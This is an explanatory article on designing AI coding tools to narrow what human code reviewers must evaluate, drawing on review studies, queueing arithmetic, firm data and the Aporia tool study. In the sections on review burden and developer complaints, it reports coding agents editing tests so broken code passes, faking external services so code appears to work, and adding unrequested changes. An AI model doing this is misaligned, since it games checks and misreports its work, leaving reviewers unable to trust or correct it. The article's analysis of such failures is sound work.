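# Designing AI coding tools to narrow what humans must review

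## What a person reviewing AI-written code has to evaluate

Code review is the practice of having a second programmer read a proposed change to a program before it takes effect. It is routine in companies and open-source projects. For decades people wrote the changes, and reviewers could roughly keep pace with them. Coding agents (AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, and deliver a finished code change) now write code faster than people can review it. One response is to design agents and the tools around them to give reviewers fewer and clearer things to evaluate, rather than to produce more code. Whether a tool achieves this depends on what a reviewer has to evaluate, which includes much more than the code.

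### From request to merge

Suppose the support staff at an online shop want to see customers' invoices, and a developer passes the request to a coding agent. The agent works on a branch, an isolated copy of the code, and produces a diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. The agent or the developer then submits the change for approval by opening a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the code the team shares. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the reviewer sees a description, the discussion so far, the results of automated checks such as tests and security scans, and the diff, which they can comment on line by line. The reviewer approves the change or asks for revisions. Once the pull request has the required approvals and passes the required checks, someone merges it, and the rest of the team builds on the new code.

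Teams can set who may approve code, and the options are changing. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the required approval for the coding agent's work must come from someone other than the developer who assigned the task. In September 2026, however, GitHub began letting its AI reviewer approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the option is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths. If they turn it on, the AI's approval counts toward the required number, so a team that requires only one approval could merge a change that no second person has read.

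### What review is for

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the pull request to the much more elaborate inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, which were meetings with a moderator, fixed roles and written checklists. Fagan reported that inspections caught most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%. A later study found that people spotted most defects while preparing alone, which made the meetings hard to justify, and reviewers moved first to mailing lists and then to web pages.

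Finding defects is still the main reason developers give for reviewing code, but reviews deal with defects less than they expect. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. They found that reviews also spread knowledge, kept teams aware of each other's work and turned up alternative solutions.

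Review also protects the design of the whole system. Google's guidance, as freeCodeCamp's *What Google Taught Me About Code Reviews* relays it, has reviewers ask whether a change belongs in the codebase and whether it integrates well with the rest. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) note in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* that OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, and the Debian operating-system project both require human review of every pull request for security and accountability. One developer they interviewed was reluctant to automate review for a different reason, calling it "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

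Even if a machine found every defect, a team would still need someone who knows how the product works and is accountable for it. Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that full automation would start to sound inevitable if review existed only to find defects.

### What the reviewer has to settle

A reviewer can approve an agent's code with one click, but first has to determine whether the agent built the right thing, whether it built it correctly, and whether it changed anything else.

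The request to let support staff see invoices leaves open whether they can see every invoice or only those of customers who have asked for help, and whether outside contractors count as support staff. These are design decisions, choices about how the software should behave that the request didn't settle. If nobody makes them, the agent will, and nothing in the diff will mark the resulting lines as choices. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among the 322 who answered the relevant questions, 56% said they now spend more effort verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Asked whether their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed.

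Automated checks help most with evaluating correctness, but code can pass its tests and still be wrong. One interviewee described an AI-written fix to a mail product that repaired the fault but would have broken the way people view their mail nearly all of the time. The team noticed only after the change was in. In the survey, 40% said they encounter subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted authoring, while 26% said less often.

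Reviewers also have to evaluate changes that nobody asked for. Another interviewee complained that agents tend to add things a project will not need. That reviewer now keeps asking authors "do we mean to do that?", and the answer is often no. Somebody has to maintain every such addition. A careful reader can in principle find them all in the diff, but they look the same as the lines that were requested.

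Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* instructs reviewers to read every changed line. This is a good way to catch additions, but it helps much less in judging whether the agent built the right thing, because the reasons for a change are mostly found outside the change itself.

### Review burden is not line count

Review burden is the human time and attention needed to reach a justified decision on a change. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) defines a broader "oversight burden" that also includes repairing and integrating the AI's output. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing review tools because it covers only the work of deciding.

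It is tempting to measure this burden in lines. Here is the whole diff that the invoice request might produce:

```diff
- return user.id == invoice.owner_id
+ return user.id == invoice.owner_id or user.role == "support"
```

A diff might replace one line so that anyone with the role "support" can open an invoice, where before only its owner could. A programmer can read this change in seconds, but approving it requires information that isn't in the diff. The reviewer has to find out who holds the support role, because if some business customers have support accounts, they can now read everybody's invoices. The reviewer also has to find every other place where the program relies on this check. If the refund page uses it, the change also lets support staff issue refunds.

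Two hundred lines of generated tests for a function that formats dates might contain forty cases, all built the same way, each with an input and an expected output. The reviewer only has to check the pairs and confirm that unusual cases, such as leap years, are included. A mistake would do little harm, because customers never run the tests.

But test code sometimes needs careful review. Suppose an existing test asserts that a contractor cannot open an invoice, and the agent deletes the word "not" so that the test passes. That one-word edit removes the evidence that something went wrong.

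The effort needed to review a change depends largely on the harm it could do and the context a person needs to judge it. *Agentic Code Review* makes a stronger claim, that the review a change needs depends ["almost entirely on its blast radius"](*Agentic Code Review*).

The blast radius of a change is the extent of what a fault in it could break. Long or poorly explained changes also take more time to review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they encountered pull requests that were too large at least half the time, and 34% said they spent extra time understanding poorly explained ones that often. Gəruslu holds that the work of oversight grows more than proportionally with the size and vagueness of requests. That is plausible, but it is based on project experience and a synthesis of eight sources, seven of them practitioners' posts, without measurements of review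 time.

### Judging a tool by what it leaves to evaluate

The design proposal is to judge a coding tool by how little a person must evaluate to reach a justified decision, rather than by how much code it produces. A tool that showed only an approve button would leave a person almost nothing to evaluate, but the approval would be worthless because it would not be justified. The reviewer needs grounds for believing that the change does what people wanted, does it correctly and does nothing else.

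*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) calls for agents that choose evidence to suit the task and the user, so that someone who asked for a web page sees the page and not only its code. It also cautions that unit tests, the usual evidence, may not suit the user's expertise. Someone who has to study generated tests before trusting generated code may not save any effort. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 860 Microsoft developers about where they do and don't want AI. The developers wanted it to take over the work surrounding their craft but not the craft itself, even for tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle. The analysis suggests that what a tool leaves to developers may matter as much to its value as what it does for them.

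The term "decision-bound" has no settled definition in the literature. Here it describes a coding tool designed to limit what a person must evaluate to a limited set of stated choices and the evidence for them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest published idea, "decision-oriented programming", in which programmer and agent keep an explicit record of design decisions. For the invoice change, a decision-bound tool might state that support staff can open any invoice, that contractors cannot, and that refunds work as before, with a test result attached to each statement. InfoQ (2026) described a similar division of labour, which its proponent, Stern, calls "grey box". People specify precisely what the code must do and check the results against evidence, without inspecting the implementation line by line. The engineer who approves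 the change stays fully responsible for it.

A decision-bound tool can still write a lot of code. It could generate thousands of lines behind one well-tested choice, while the two-line access check, delivered without explanation, would fail the definition. The aim is also not to speed up review, because a reviewer who goes through the same diff faster still has just as much to decide. Developers already feel pressure to be quick, and one interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". A person still makes the decisions, unlike in proposals to end human review altogether.

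The list of choices that the tool shows the reviewer can be incomplete or too long. If the tool leaves out a decision the agent made, the reviewer approves something they never saw. Stack Overflow's *Coding agents are giving everyone decision fatigue* (2026) points out that people who make decisions all day make them less reliably, so a tool that turned a 300-line diff into forty questions might well make the review worse.

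### What developers complain about

Some of the most detailed evidence on what current tools leave to reviewers comes from people annoyed with those tools. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) studied how developers talk about "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content that looks competent, takes little effort to make and comes in bulk. In September 2025 they searched three Reddit programming forums and the discussion site Hacker News for that exact phrase. After dropping one thread, they had 1,154 posts. They developed 15 themes and used the AI system Claude Code to assign them to the posts. One researcher then checked every label over four rounds and changed 234.

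Among the 978 posts that received at least one theme, the most common themes were the incentives that reward slop (256 posts), the limitations of the AI tools (227) and ways of coping (226). One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. Another reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review* treats that situation as a failure of responsibility, in which the author has done no visible checking and leaves all of it to the reviewer.

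The specific failures are more useful to a designer than the general frustration. Agents changed tests so that broken code would pass. One agent invented external services and wrote stand-ins for them, so the code appeared to work. In another case, a more serious version of the invoice example, an AI-written change made a routine exit early and skip most of the authorization checks.

Baltes and colleagues base their advice to tool makers on failures like these. They say tools should make uncertainty visible, explain changes, and flag any change to tests, security mechanisms or external dependencies (the outside code a program relies on). Tools should also encourage small, incremental changes, make their output easy to inspect, and show where AI was involved. These measures would direct a reviewer to the two-line access check before the 200 lines of date tests.

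The study did not test whether the advice works. It also cannot show how common the failures are, because a search for "AI slop" finds people who already think the output is slop. None of the posts is later than September 2025, which is a long time ago for coding agents. Newman and colleagues surveyed a random sample of developers a year later and found a more mixed picture. 34% said they now see pull requests without adequate evidence of testing more often, and 34% said less often. Missing context in descriptions had become less common. But the same developers favoured remedies similar to those Baltes and colleagues propose. Out of 14 strategies that did not involve AI review, they most often picked two as helpful: having authors review their own changes first, and telling reviewers more about the intent and decisions behind a change.

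The first step in designing a decision-bound tool is to measure how much more code is generated than people can check. The next steps are to settle design decisions before any code exists, keep each change small, and use tests and proofs so that people don't have to read the implementation. The designer then chooses which changes still need human review and presents them well. The last step is to test whether developers still judge for themselves.

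## Measuring how far generated code outruns human checking

Whether a team can keep up with its coding agents depends on how many changes arrive, how long each takes to review and how many faults get past review. Researchers and companies have measured all three. Most find that review has become slower or less thorough, but they disagree about how reviewers respond when too much code arrives.

### Why review falls behind

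Xia and Miller (2026) argue in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* that reviewers could once keep pace because people wrote code only as fast as they could understand it. Agents can write code faster than that, but people still can't review it faster than they can understand it.

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is an extreme case. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The original had about 535,000 lines. If the new version is about as long, reading all of it in those 11 days would have meant reading about 49,000 lines a day, or 100 lines a minute for eight hours without a break. Nobody can review code that fast, so any confidence in the port has to rest mostly on something other than one person's reading.

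In an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on codebases they knew well, but believed it had made them faster. The tools in that trial are nearly two years old, and according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (2026), METR's later estimates could not reliably establish how large the current gains are. The trial is still a good reason not to use developers' sense of their own speed as a measure here.

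People read no faster than before, and they tend to read less carefully when there is more to read. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 repositories. Reviewers gave pull requests of more than 1,000 lines a quarter of the attention per line that they gave mid-sized ones, and 509 approvals came faster than anyone could have read the diff. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the changes they approve, so it has an interest in finding that reviewers don't read them.

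Changes have become larger as well as more frequent. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in each change that a person merged into Meta's shared code rose by 105.9% over a year. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that increase to agents. If both figures hold for the same developers, each of them now sends reviewers about three times as many lines as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Some of the extra lines are unnecessary edits, which a tool can prevent.

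Faults in AI-written code can also be hard to see. A reviewer may be able to tell from clumsy code that a colleague was struggling, but an agent writes fluent code with sensible names even where the logic is wrong. LeadDev, which publishes and runs events for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 58% said they understand the intent of such changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

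Finally, a reviewer can ask a colleague why they wrote a change the way they did, but a person who submits an agent's change may not know the reasons behind it. The agent can produce an explanation on request, but the reviewer then has to check that too. Only 18% of the LeadDev respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in 28 months of records from one software company. It compared AI-authored pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the company began pushing for AI use, the AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. That would fit reviewers asking questions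 rather than demanding corrections, although the AI-authored changes might have been harder in ways the comparison missed.

### How a queue turns more code into long delays

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a team that is coping well today can fall far behind after a modest increase in code.

Suppose a team has 480 minutes of reviewing time a day and an average review takes 24 minutes. It can review 20 changes a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

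mean time in days = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both capacity and arrivals are in changes per day. At 15 arrivals a day, the average change takes 1/(20 − 15) = 0.2 days, or 96 minutes, of which 24 are the review itself. At 19 arrivals it takes 1/(20 − 19) = 1 full working day. The team received 27% more changes and the delay grew fivefold.

Backlogs form even below full capacity because changes arrive irregularly, and reviewers can't save idle time from quiet hours for the busy hours when changes pile up. At 15 arrivals a day, a quarter of the team's capacity is free to clear the pile, and on average three changes are waiting or under review. At 19, only a twentieth is free, and the average is 19 changes. At 20 or more, there is no stable average and the backlog grows without limit. At 25, for instance, it grows by about five changes a day.

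Making each change easier to review lets people check more changes in the same time. If the average review takes 16 minutes instead of 24, 480 minutes is enough for 30 changes instead of 20.

| Changes arriving per day | Mean time at capacity 20 | Mean time at capacity 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2 days | 0.07 days |
| 19 | 1 day | 0.09 days |
| 25 | backlog grows | 0.2 days |
| 29 | backlog grows | 1 day |

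For a team that receives 19 changes a day, cutting review time by a third reduces the total delay for each change by more than 90%, from a day to about 44 minutes. This is the strongest arithmetical argument for tools that reduce what a person must evaluate. But if the team uses the extra capacity to take on 29 changes a day, it will again wait a day for each one.

The formula assumes that changes arrive randomly and independently, and that review times also vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the team shares a single queue and takes the next change as soon as it has time. The shared queue is the least realistic assumption, because not everyone can review everything. Suppose two specialists each have half of the team's reviewing time and receive half of the changes. If 19 changes arrive per day in total, each specialist receives 9.5 and can review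 10, so the average time is 1/(10 − 9.5) = 2 days, twice as long as with a shared queue.

*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that, in records from 655 firms, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. A company can't add such reviewers just by hiring, because new people first have to learn the code.

Real backlogs don't grow forever, though, because people work late, managers move staff into reviewing, or reviewers start to skim. The model can't predict which response will happen, and the consequences are very different.

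### What happened inside companies

The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, to compare firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools. Because firms adopted at different times, those that had not yet adopted show what would have happened without the tools, as long as the two groups would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

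Chen and Stratton's August version covered 718 firms, with data up to March 2026. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. To see whether customers got more software, they counted resolved issues, the tasks a team marks as finished once the code is in use. Resolved issues did not increase significantly, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The average issue had not become larger either, judging by how long a machine-learning model predicted it would take.

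The November version covers 655 firms up to August 2026, and by Woodruff's account its effects are larger. Lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the paper treats the last result as borderline. The estimate for finished work is now above the upper limit given in the August version, so the gap between code written and work finished is less certain than it seemed in summer. But the gap is still large, and much of it appears at review. Pull requests took 56.1% longer to go from submission to approval. They waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and active review took 58.5% longer.

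Reviewers at these firms wrote 38.6% more comments per change, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. The firms moved people into reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour spent on it rose by 43.4%, while the labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. These findings do not fit the standard account, in which AI produces so much code that reviewers give up and approve everything. Two days before he discussed the new version, Woodruff had written that most teams end up rubber-stamping and that what they ship breaks more often. He withdrew both claims after reading it.

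The queue model helps show why approval still got slower. For the team with 15 changes a day and room for 20, a 35.7% rise brings the load to just over 20, more than it can handle. If the team also spends 43.4% more time reviewing, its capacity rises to almost 29 changes a day, and the average change should get through in 0.12 days, down from 0.2. Approval at the real firms became slower, so each change probably took more work to review, a problem that adding reviewers won't solve if changes keep getting harder to review.

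Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. In their model, if review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Five-year simulations of this technology deserve little trust as forecasts, but the gap between the two results indicates how much money firms could think they are losing to careful review.

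He and colleagues found something closer to the rubber stamp. They studied a customer-support software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at around half of all pull requests, so their number grew along with the total.

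One explanation for the difference may be the company's target. Everyone there knew that management was counting merged pull requests, and a demanding reviewer would have held the count down. He and colleagues also studied only this one company, which they chose partly because it was unusually favourable to AI adoption, with no limits on spending for the tools. The firms in the Jellyfish data aren't fully representative either because, as Woodruff notes, companies that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most.

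In open-source projects, a few very prolific contributors may cause much of the problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks projects for AI research and development on GitHub. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183%. Throughout that period, projects reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. They typically reviewed those with such signs less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally instead of each pull request. Review rates were below 30% for accounts that use automation tools to submit large numbers of changes. A team with this pattern might do better to limit a handful of accounts than to change how everyone reviews.

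Developers' own accounts mostly agree with the records. In the LeadDev survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, Kerner reports. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%. CodeRabbit profits if managers believe that human reviewers are overloaded, so these answers are best treated as support for the measured data. That data is hard to reconcile with the 82% who said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging. Many of those reviews could be silent approvals, which a survey question about "reviewing" would not distinguish from careful reading.

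### What happens to the code after merging

Slow review would matter less if generated code were as good as human-written code. Xia and Miller tested this on 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 through May 2026. They identified which commits (saved sets of changes) came from agents, then tracked every added line until a later commit modified or deleted it or the period ended. They also classified each later commit by purpose, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

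Overall, people and agents replaced agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones. The estimated rate was 11% higher for agent-written lines, with an uncertainty range from 15% lower to 45% higher. A team that measured only how much of its agents' code survived would not notice a problem.

The reasons for the replacements differed. Agent-written lines had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts (changes that undo an earlier one). Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. Most agent-written code needed no correction in that time, but if a team triples its output and the higher correction rate holds, it will have more than four times as many lines to correct. Xia and Miller also ran automated security scanners on the changes and found 1.5 times as many serious weaknesses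 per line in agent-written source code as in human-written source code.

Agents did close to half of the bug-fixing on agent-written code, and people did the rest. When the agent-written share of a repository was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit the following month was a correction were about 9% higher. Some of the work that agents save at the writing stage is therefore needed later for repairs.

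In projects that merged more pull requests without any review, people and agents replaced agent-written lines at a higher rate relative to human-written ones. This relative rate was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests merged without review. The link may not be causal, because careless projects may both skip review and write worse instructions for their agents. The six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined, including missing review, together explained only about 6% of the variation between projects. Developers also often paste in AI-written code without labelling it, so some lines counted as human came from AI, which probably makes the difference between agents and people look smaller than it is.

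He and colleagues saw no such deterioration. At their company, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they looked only 7 and 14 days ahead and could not tell whether a fix touched the same lines. They say their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out slower damage.

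The sources conflict most on production faults. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros, another company that sells engineering analytics. In that data, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports, and their method is better suited to separating the effect of AI from other factors, but their data don't cover incidents. The results might differ because reviewers catch ordinary bugs while more of the serious failures get through, or because the firms in the Faros data coped less well.

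### What a team should measure

Many teams couldn't answer these questions about their own code. In the LeadDev survey, 24% of respondents said their organisation tracks no review metrics. Among the rest, more track how much AI they use (30%) than how many defects reach production (22%).

Lines of code and merged pull requests are the easiest things to count, but both are misleading. More lines give a team more to read and maintain. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) compares a 741% increase in code written with a 20% increase in releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes in producing software, so more of one achieves little without more of the other. They found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

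The number of merged pull requests does not show how many a human reviewed or how much was spent on AI tools to produce them, though it seems a better measure because each has passed some kind of approval. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number roughly doubled, and the increase seems to have been real work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not splitting their changes into smaller pieces to raise the count, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But nearly a third of pull requests were now being merged without human review, and spending on AI tools per pull request had risen more than tenfold.

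The most direct measure of the work a tool leaves for people is review time per change, the minutes a person spends reviewing it. Most dashboards instead show the time from submission to approval, which combines reading and waiting. Both grew by almost 60% in Chen and Stratton's data, but they need different remedies. If changes mainly wait, a team can reassign reviews. Long reading times suggest that the changes themselves are hard to judge. Teams that can't record reading time could ask reviewers to note it for a sample of changes.

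Woodruff points out that a team can cut its approval times by making changes easier to understand or by letting more of them through automatically, and that a dashboard would show the same improvement for both. For this reason, He and colleagues advise setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also suggest tracking which code humans no longer look at.

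Queue age is how long unreviewed changes have been waiting. It shows delays earlier than the average duration of finished reviews, which leaves out every change still waiting. If reviewers take the quick changes first, that average can improve while the difficult ones wait for weeks. Meta's measure, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours, avoids this problem if changes still waiting after a day count as misses.

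Rework covers the revisions that reviewers request before merging and the corrections made afterwards. In Xia and Miller's data, corrections were most frequent in the first few weeks but continued for months, so a two-week window would miss many of them. Recording why a line changed also helps, because replacing working code to add a feature is normal, and counting it as rework would penalise the parts of a product that are developing fastest.

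Escaped defects are faults that reach production, where customers can run into them. Teams often divide them by the number of changes, which can hide a rise in the total. At the company that He and colleagues studied, heavier AI use was associated with 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer but only 1.4 times as many reverts, so the share of changes that were reverted fell even though the number rose. Customers are affected by the total number of faults, so a team should report the total as well as the rate.

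These figures mean little without a baseline from before the team adopted its agent or review tool, because code review had problems long before AI. Houck cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which large changes and unclear motivation were among the main complaints. Only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code under review. With a baseline, a team can separate these older problems from the effects of a new tool and check whether a decision-bound tool reduces the minutes people spend on each change without increasing rework or escaped defects.

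## Settling design decisions before the code is written

When a request leaves design decisions to the agent, the reviewer has to work out from the diff what the agent decided, and some decisions don't show up there. For example, if the agent treats outside contractors as support staff, the only sign is a missing condition, which the reviewer won't notice unless they happen to think of contractors.

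An explanation from the agent is of limited help. Before building the tool described in *Beyond Code Generation*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Jun and colleagues (2025) had five students make small interactive programs with ChatGPT and Claude over six weeks. The chatbots' summaries left out critical decisions or buried them in paragraphs that the students almost never read closely. The students discussed a hidden choice only when it had an effect they could see. An access rule often has no visible effect during testing, because a developer logged in as an administrator can open everything.

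The alternative is to settle design decisions before the code exists, when they are easy to change. When junior colleagues asked how to get better at reading code, a programmer who blogs as ezyang advised them, in *Read Less, Steer More*, to treat the agent as a very fast typist and tell it exactly what they want. People don't complain about having to read code they just wrote, and the more a person directs the agent, the less effort its code takes to read.

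### How Aporia turns a request into decisions

Decision-oriented programming, which Kasibatla and colleagues proposed in April 2026, makes each decision the unit of work for both programmer and agent. They tried out the idea by building Aporia, a tool that runs inside a code editor and uses three copies of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, one each for generating questions, writing tests and writing the program.

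Their example is a website for managing an academic conference, where authors submit papers and reviewers judge them. At first, every logged-in user can see everything about every paper. Nikos, a fictional developer, wants to restrict that and types the goal into a sidebar. Aporia displays yes/no questions about it, including whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Clicking that question shows an argument for each answer, with links to the relevant existing code. Nikos answers yes. The question also reminds him that he doesn't want reviewers to know who the authors are, so he adds a comment that reviewing should be double-blind.

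His answer goes into the Decision Bank, a list of everything he has decided so far. He can change or revoke any entry and add decisions that Aporia didn't raise, such as letting administrators always see everything. For each decision, Aporia writes a suite of automated tests, with a short summary above each test. One summary might read "A reviewer assigned to papers 2 and 3 can open paper 3." When Nikos thinks the design is complete, he clicks a button, and the agent writes the code and runs the tests. He then tries out the site, using the Decision Bank as a checklist.

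An ordinary planning agent would instead have given Nikos a long document. Somewhere in it, the agent would have written that authors should not learn who reviewed their papers, to keep the process blind. That sounds reasonable, and Nikos would probably have approved it without noticing that the agent had picked single-blind reviewing, in which reviewers still know who wrote each paper.

Kasibatla and colleagues made up this scenario to explain their tool, so it isn't evidence that the tool works. Neither the plan nor Aporia's question mentions double-blind reviewing. Nikos thinks of it because he has to stop and answer a related question. If the method helps this way in practice, a question can be useful even when it isn't quite the right one.

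Each decision in Aporia must be a choice about behaviour that is mostly independent of the other decisions, small enough to understand at a glance, and concrete enough to test. In trials of early versions, programmers found it taxing to write out every answer, so the questions became yes/no with an optional comment. They also felt overwhelmed when they saw too many questions at once and had to wait when they saw too few, so Aporia shows five at a time.

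### The Aporia study

Kasibatla and colleagues tested Aporia with 14 programmers: six professionals, six graduate students and two undergraduates. Each participant did one 25-minute task with Aporia and another with Claude Code alone, in varying order. One task was to control who can see which details of a paper, and the other was to give administrators a filtered, ranked list of eligible reviewers. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so any difference should come from the way of working.

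Participants made 2.99 times as many decisions overall, including those they volunteered, with Aporia as with Claude Code. They made 13.5 times as many in response to a question, but that is unsurprising because Claude Code asked questions only occasionally. The exact overall multiple depends partly on judgement, because the researchers divided participants' chat messages to Claude Code into separate decisions by hand. But nine of the 14 participants also said that Aporia raised points they had not considered.

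The researchers then tested whether participants understood what they had built by asking them to describe the rules they had just implemented, without access to the code or the site. The researchers split each description into single policies, such as whether authors can see reviews, and compared these with what the code did. On average, 4.7% of the described policies were wrong with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when they could open the PDF of any paper.

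The paper also reports that wrong beliefs were 79% less likely with Aporia, a risk ratio of 0.21. The raw percentages, 4.7% with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code, give a ratio of 0.39, or only 61% less likely. The ratios differ because 0.21 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for which task a participant did and whether it came first or second. The design was nearly balanced on both, so such a large shift is surprising, and the paper doesn't explain it. Both ratios also rest on very few errors. Participants described about 11 policies per task, so the percentages correspond to roughly 7 wrong beliefs with Aporia and 18 with Claude Code among all 14 people. The raw percentages are safer to quote.

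Participants reported similar mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration with both tools, but the study was too small to establish that the workload was equal. Four participants said Aporia felt less demanding.

Participants described changes they had designed themselves, and no second person reviewed those changes, so the results can't show that Aporia saves review time. Aporia adds work at the start, because somebody has to make three times as many decisions. Any saving would have to come later, when a reviewer reads a list of decisions instead of reconstructing them, and Kasibatla and colleagues did not measure that. The sessions lasted about 90 minutes, so they also couldn't show whether a Decision Bank stays accurate through months of changes.

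The study also doesn't show that Aporia gives people calibrated confidence, meaning more confidence when they are right. Participants rated how sure they were that the code matched their intent, before and after describing it in detail. The two ratings correlated strongly with Aporia (0.70) and weakly with Claude Code (0.26). Kasibatla and colleagues attribute the stronger correlation to the thinking participants had already done while using Aporia. But the correlation only measures whether the people who were most confident before were still the most confident afterwards. It could be perfect even if everyone were wrong both times. To test calibration, the researchers would have had to compare the ratings with participants' errors. With only 14 people, the difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance.

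### Written plans and specifications

The mainstream tools use documents to settle design decisions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the project and proposes an approach, but does not change the code until the developer approves. Anthropic recommends this mode to avoid solving the wrong problem, and developers can edit the plan directly. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a similar read-only mode for Google's agent.

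The engineer has to read the whole plan. A course from Anthropic suggests that the plan name the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that will show the change works. The engineer should then ask what the change could break and which step is riskiest. The approved plan goes into the project's files next to the code, so a reviewer who wasn't part of the planning can look up what the engineer agreed to.

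Kiro, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services, splits this material into three files, which according to Kiro's *Concepts* contain the requirements, the technical design and the list of tasks. Each requirement follows the pattern "WHEN ... THE SYSTEM SHALL ...". In the invoice example, one might read "WHEN a contractor opens an invoice, THE SYSTEM SHALL deny access". Kiro's documentation recommends the pattern because such sentences are easy to turn into tests. The pattern also makes it difficult to be vague. However, it does not separate the rules a person asked for from those the agent made up, so both look equally official.

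Kiro can also check the requirements for contradictions, ambiguities and gaps before the design begins. For people in a hurry, Kiro's guide to specifications describes a Quick Plan, which generates the requirements, design and tasks in one pass without stopping for approval. This avoids interruptions, but a person no longer has to look at each part before the agent starts the next.

People can easily approve a long document without reading it carefully. Kasibatla and colleagues cite earlier studies in which programmers struggled to check an agent's code against its plan and lost track of their decisions after several revisions. In their own study, one participant realised only while filling in the survey that they had been "not careful enough to approve the plan". They had forgotten that access might depend on a paper's status as well as the user's role.

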